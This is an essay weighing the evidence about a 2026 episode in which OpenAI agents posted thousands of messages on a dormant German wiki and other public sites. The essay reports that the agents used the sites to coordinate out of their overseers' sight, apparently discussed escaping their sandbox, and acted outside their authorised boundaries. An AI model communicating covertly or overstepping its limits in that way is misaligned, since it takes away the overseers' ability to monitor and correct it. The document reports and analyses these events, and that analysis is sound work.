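*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) takes most of the dates before August from the researchers' report. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds the visits from OpenAI's addresses and the company's later documents.

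| Date in 2026 | Event | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a wiki | Edit history |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki | Edit history |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and cleans them up | Edit history |
| 16 to 22 June | Agents make about 13,000 edits, then stop | Edit history |
| 21 and 22 June | Visitors arrive from OpenAI addresses | Server logs |
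| 1 and 2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic | Edit history |
| 26 August | OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach omits the wiki | Company document |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the edits | The researchers' own account |
| 31 August | OpenAI answers questions from Congress, with a footnote about May and June | A congressman's reply, which quotes the footnote |
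| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | Edit history, server logs and anonymous insiders |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the episode | Company statement |
| 9 September | Reuters reports more than 10 further sites | Public traces, not all verified |

The wiki's software recorded the edits as they happened, so these dates don't depend on anyone's memory. The researchers also published their data, and Willison turned it into a public, searchable database. Readers who distrust the researchers can therefore check that the activity occurred and when, but they can't learn from the edits what OpenAI's executives knew about it.

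Some disagreements about dates are easy to resolve. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the episode lasted six weeks, while Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports roughly two months. The last edits came 39 days after the first post on DseWiki and 52 days after the first test edits, so the two accounts probably count from different events.

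Other discrepancies are mistakes. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that nobody noticed until late August, but the moderator was already deleting posts on 2 June. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to summarise news reports, has two entries with larger errors. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. Anyone counting the monitor's entries would find one incident in 2023 and another in 2024, when there was a single incident in 2026.

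### Searching the open internet

The researchers were Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They had no access to OpenAI's records. After the Hugging Face breach, they wondered whether AI agents had left traces elsewhere on the internet. According to an appendix that Willison quotes, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of websites agents might be able to write to. They used a script to explore each kind and asked for well-known examples. The second wiki program on Kimi's list was the type that DseWiki appears to use.

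Mowshowitz writes instead that researchers found the message boards partly by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for a message board if it went rogue. Both accounts may be true, because the team tried several methods, but the appendix is the better source for what its authors did.

DseWiki had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, so thousands in a week were easy to notice. The same messages would have been much harder to spot on a busy site. This kind of search therefore works best on quiet sites that keep a public history, and it will miss agents that wrote on busy sites or sites that delete old posts.

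Once the researchers had published, others knew what the agents' messages looked like. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was sharing new sites. He had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A volunteer group he belongs to soon counted at least 14 sites with likely agent activity.

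In *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six sets of investigators. Many had matched data, usernames or obscure questions, such as one about cancer in Iowa, between DseWiki and other sites. One investigator counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and everyone Reuters spoke to had found more than 10. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008.

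This agreement is weaker evidence than six separate discoveries would be, because many of the investigators started from the same messages on DseWiki. If agents used a site without repeating any of those names, phrases or questions, most of the investigators would have missed it. The shared starting point also makes the lists overlap more, as shared press coverage does for incident databases, so an estimate of the total number of sites based on that overlap would be too low. Reuters could not verify every claim, and Axios notes that nobody had yet traced most of the volunteers' new sites to a particular company.

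The later searches also make the table's first date less certain. Slade Byrd told Fortune that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The edits of 11 May, the earliest his team originally reported, may not have been the agents' first.

### Whose agents were they?

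Before OpenAI commented, the evidence linking it to the messages was circumstantial. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The visits from OpenAI's addresses were better evidence, though its staff might also have visited if somebody else had been impersonating the company.

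Together these clues made a strong case, since a hoaxer would have had to write thousands of technical messages on an obscure site months before anyone went looking. The researchers were still right to call the attribution partly an educated guess, as Ars Technica reports they did. OpenAI then confirmed it in a statement of 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. The statement refers to "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites". The company had its own records and good reason to deny the claim if it was false. Axios later wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, which is slightly too narrow because OpenAI admitted to several sites without naming them.

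The researchers listed other gaps. They could read the agents' posts but not the text each agent wrote while working through its task, so they knew what the agents told one another but often had to guess what they then did. It is also unclear how the agents settled on DseWiki. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced the choice, so that later agents started out knowing where to look, but only OpenAI could confirm this.

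Accounts differ on what the agents were supposed to be doing. Ars Technica thought OpenAI was probably testing their hacking abilities, whereas the researchers believe it had given them timed questions to answer by searching the web. The posts fit the researchers' account better, because many are about public statistics. If the researchers are right, agents can break rules during ordinary work, and developers can't dismiss the episode as a side effect of asking agents to hack.

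The dispute over whether the agents hacked the wiki is mostly about what counts as hacking. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed. More logs would not settle this, since both sides had seen the messages.

### Fifteen thousand edits or eighteen thousand posts?

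Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, ICTbusiness reported nearly 17,000 agent edits identified there, and the researchers' report gives about 18,000 posts. Reuters gave a minimum, so its figure is compatible with the two larger ones. The report's figure covers all the posts the researchers found, according to tbreak (2026).

The remaining thousand or so posts may have been on other wikis, since the agents had tried several. But Ars Technica and ICTbusiness both place all 18,000 on DseWiki. If they are right, the researchers may have counted posts and edits differently. Anyone who needs the exact figure can count the entries in the published data. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI of "nearly 20,000" posts and cited the researchers' website, so he seems to have rounded up their figure rather than made a separate count.

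The messages carried 3,700 different names, but this isn't a count of agents, because an agent could have used several names or shared one with others.

### When did OpenAI know?

The server logs suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki by 21 or 22 June. Because the edits stopped just after the visits, the researchers infer that staff discovered the messages and shut the agents down. This is plausible, but a test due to end on 22 June would have left the same pattern. The burst of edits on 1 and 2 July also suggests that any intervention by OpenAI didn't stop everything.

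Two anonymous sources told Reuters in September that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which sounds later than June. Both accounts could be true if an engineer looked at the wiki in June and senior officials heard about it in August. An address in a log shows which network a visitor used, but not who the visitor was or whom they told.

OpenAI's statements help a little. On 4 September a spokesperson said the company couldn't respond meaningfully to the report because Reuters and the researchers had refused to give it an advance copy. But the spokesperson also said the activity in Germany was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI evidently knew something about it already. The next day the company wrote that it had "considered" the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed. The past tense implies that staff had assessed the episode before the story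 broke, but OpenAI didn't say when.

Stan (2026) claims in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that no automated monitoring caught the agents. Outsiders can't know this, because either a monitoring system or a complaint may have prompted the visits in June.

### Whom did OpenAI tell?

OpenAI left the wiki out of its August report on the Hugging Face breach and argues that the two events were unrelated. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research covered events from 26 June, four days after most of the wiki activity ended. Mowshowitz sees this as OpenAI keeping the wiki away from the investigators. But there is an innocent explanation for the date. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that, in OpenAI's timeline of the breach, the agents gained administrative access on 26 June.

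OpenAI's letter to Congress is harder to defend. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members in asking the company about its security incidents. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, before the wiki story broke, Casar (2026) complained that a footnote in the reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing them or saying how many there were.

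The footnote may refer to the wiki, the Hugging Face episode, or both. The words Casar quotes don't mention a wiki, and the Hugging Face episode also began in May, when agents posted on a different message board inside OpenAI's systems. The footnote is therefore weak evidence either that OpenAI told Congress about the wiki or that the company had forgotten about it.

Casar had also asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary. The wiki seems to fit that description, although a lawyer could argue that a model in training isn't yet deployed. Mowshowitz considers the reply part of a cover-up. Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites. But almost nobody had looked at them, and a company under pressure could have hoped that nobody would.

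The evidence strongly supports the claim that OpenAI knew about the episode and didn't publish it. It doesn't show whether staff meant to conceal it, thought it too familiar to report, or put it off while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI did tell at least one authority. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but Nolan writes that the Commission would not say when it received the report.

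### Did lawyers hold back an investigation?

Four anonymous people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." No published document or log supports either side.

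The two statements don't quite contradict each other. The sources described resistance to widening the investigation, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigating one incident. Lawyers could have accepted a narrow inquiry and opposed a broad one. The denial also doesn't cover colleagues who weren't lawyers. Retellings have obscured these distinctions. In Nolan's version, employees had known about the wiki for weeks and executives had pressed them to keep quiet, a more serious accusation than the one Reuters printed.

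Sources that agree deserve more weight if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 3 (a probability of 25%) that the lawyers resisted, and thinks a source is four times as likely to report resistance if it happened as if it didn't. Two independent reports multiply the odds by 4 twice, which gives 16 to 3, or 84%. If both sources are repeating one person, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds are 4 to 3, or 57%.

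With four independent sources, the probability would be about 99%, but if all four heard the story from the same colleague, it would still be 57%. Reuters describes the four only as "familiar with the matter", which could mean someone who argued with the lawyers or someone who heard about it secondhand. The reporters may know how each source learned of it, but readers don't.

Readers can account for uncertainty about whether two sources are independent. Suppose each source would report the resistance 80% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't, and there is an even chance that the two sources are the same. The chance of hearing both reports is then 72% if the claim is true (the average of 64% and 80%) and 12% if it is false (the average of 4% and 20%). The reports are six times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the claim's probability from 25% to 67%.

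OpenAI's denial should lower the estimate only slightly, because most companies would deny such a claim whether or not it was true. If OpenAI would deny a false claim 95% of the time and a true one 80% of the time, its denial lowers the estimate from 84% to 82%.

Triangulation, or checking a claim against independent sources of different kinds, gives much firmer results where it is possible. The edit history, people close to the company and OpenAI itself all support the claim that OpenAI's agents wrote on DseWiki, and it is very unlikely that all three are wrong in the same way. The claim about the lawyers has only one kind of source. The many articles that repeat it add no evidence because they rely on the same Reuters story.

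### What would settle the disputes

The best evidence of when OpenAI learned about the wiki would be its internal messages from around 21 June. They should show who first noticed the agents, what that person thought was happening and how far up the company the news went. Blumenthal asked OpenAI when it learned that its agents might have used other sites, and when the board's safety committee heard about the breaches. The European Commission could help by disclosing when OpenAI filed its incident report. If OpenAI filed it in June or July, it considered the episode serious enough for a regulator long before it told the public. A report filed after 4 September would be much weaker evidence of what OpenAI thought at the time.

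Drafts of the letter to Congress, which OpenAI's staff wrote before the wiki became a scandal, would probably show what the footnote meant.

The dispute about the lawyers may last longest, since OpenAI can claim that their advice is privileged. But the investigators who wanted a wider inquiry probably put their proposal in writing to people who weren't lawyers, and those messages may be easier to obtain. Investigators could also testify under oath about what they asked to examine and what happened next. In September, Democratic congressman Pat Ryan promised hearings if his party won the House in the November midterms.

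OpenAI's records of what its agents sent to the internet should give a far better count of the affected sites than any search from outside. Site owners could check that count against their server logs. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not been in touch. Researchers who want to make the comparison should ask the owners for their logs soon, because small sites often don't keep them for long.
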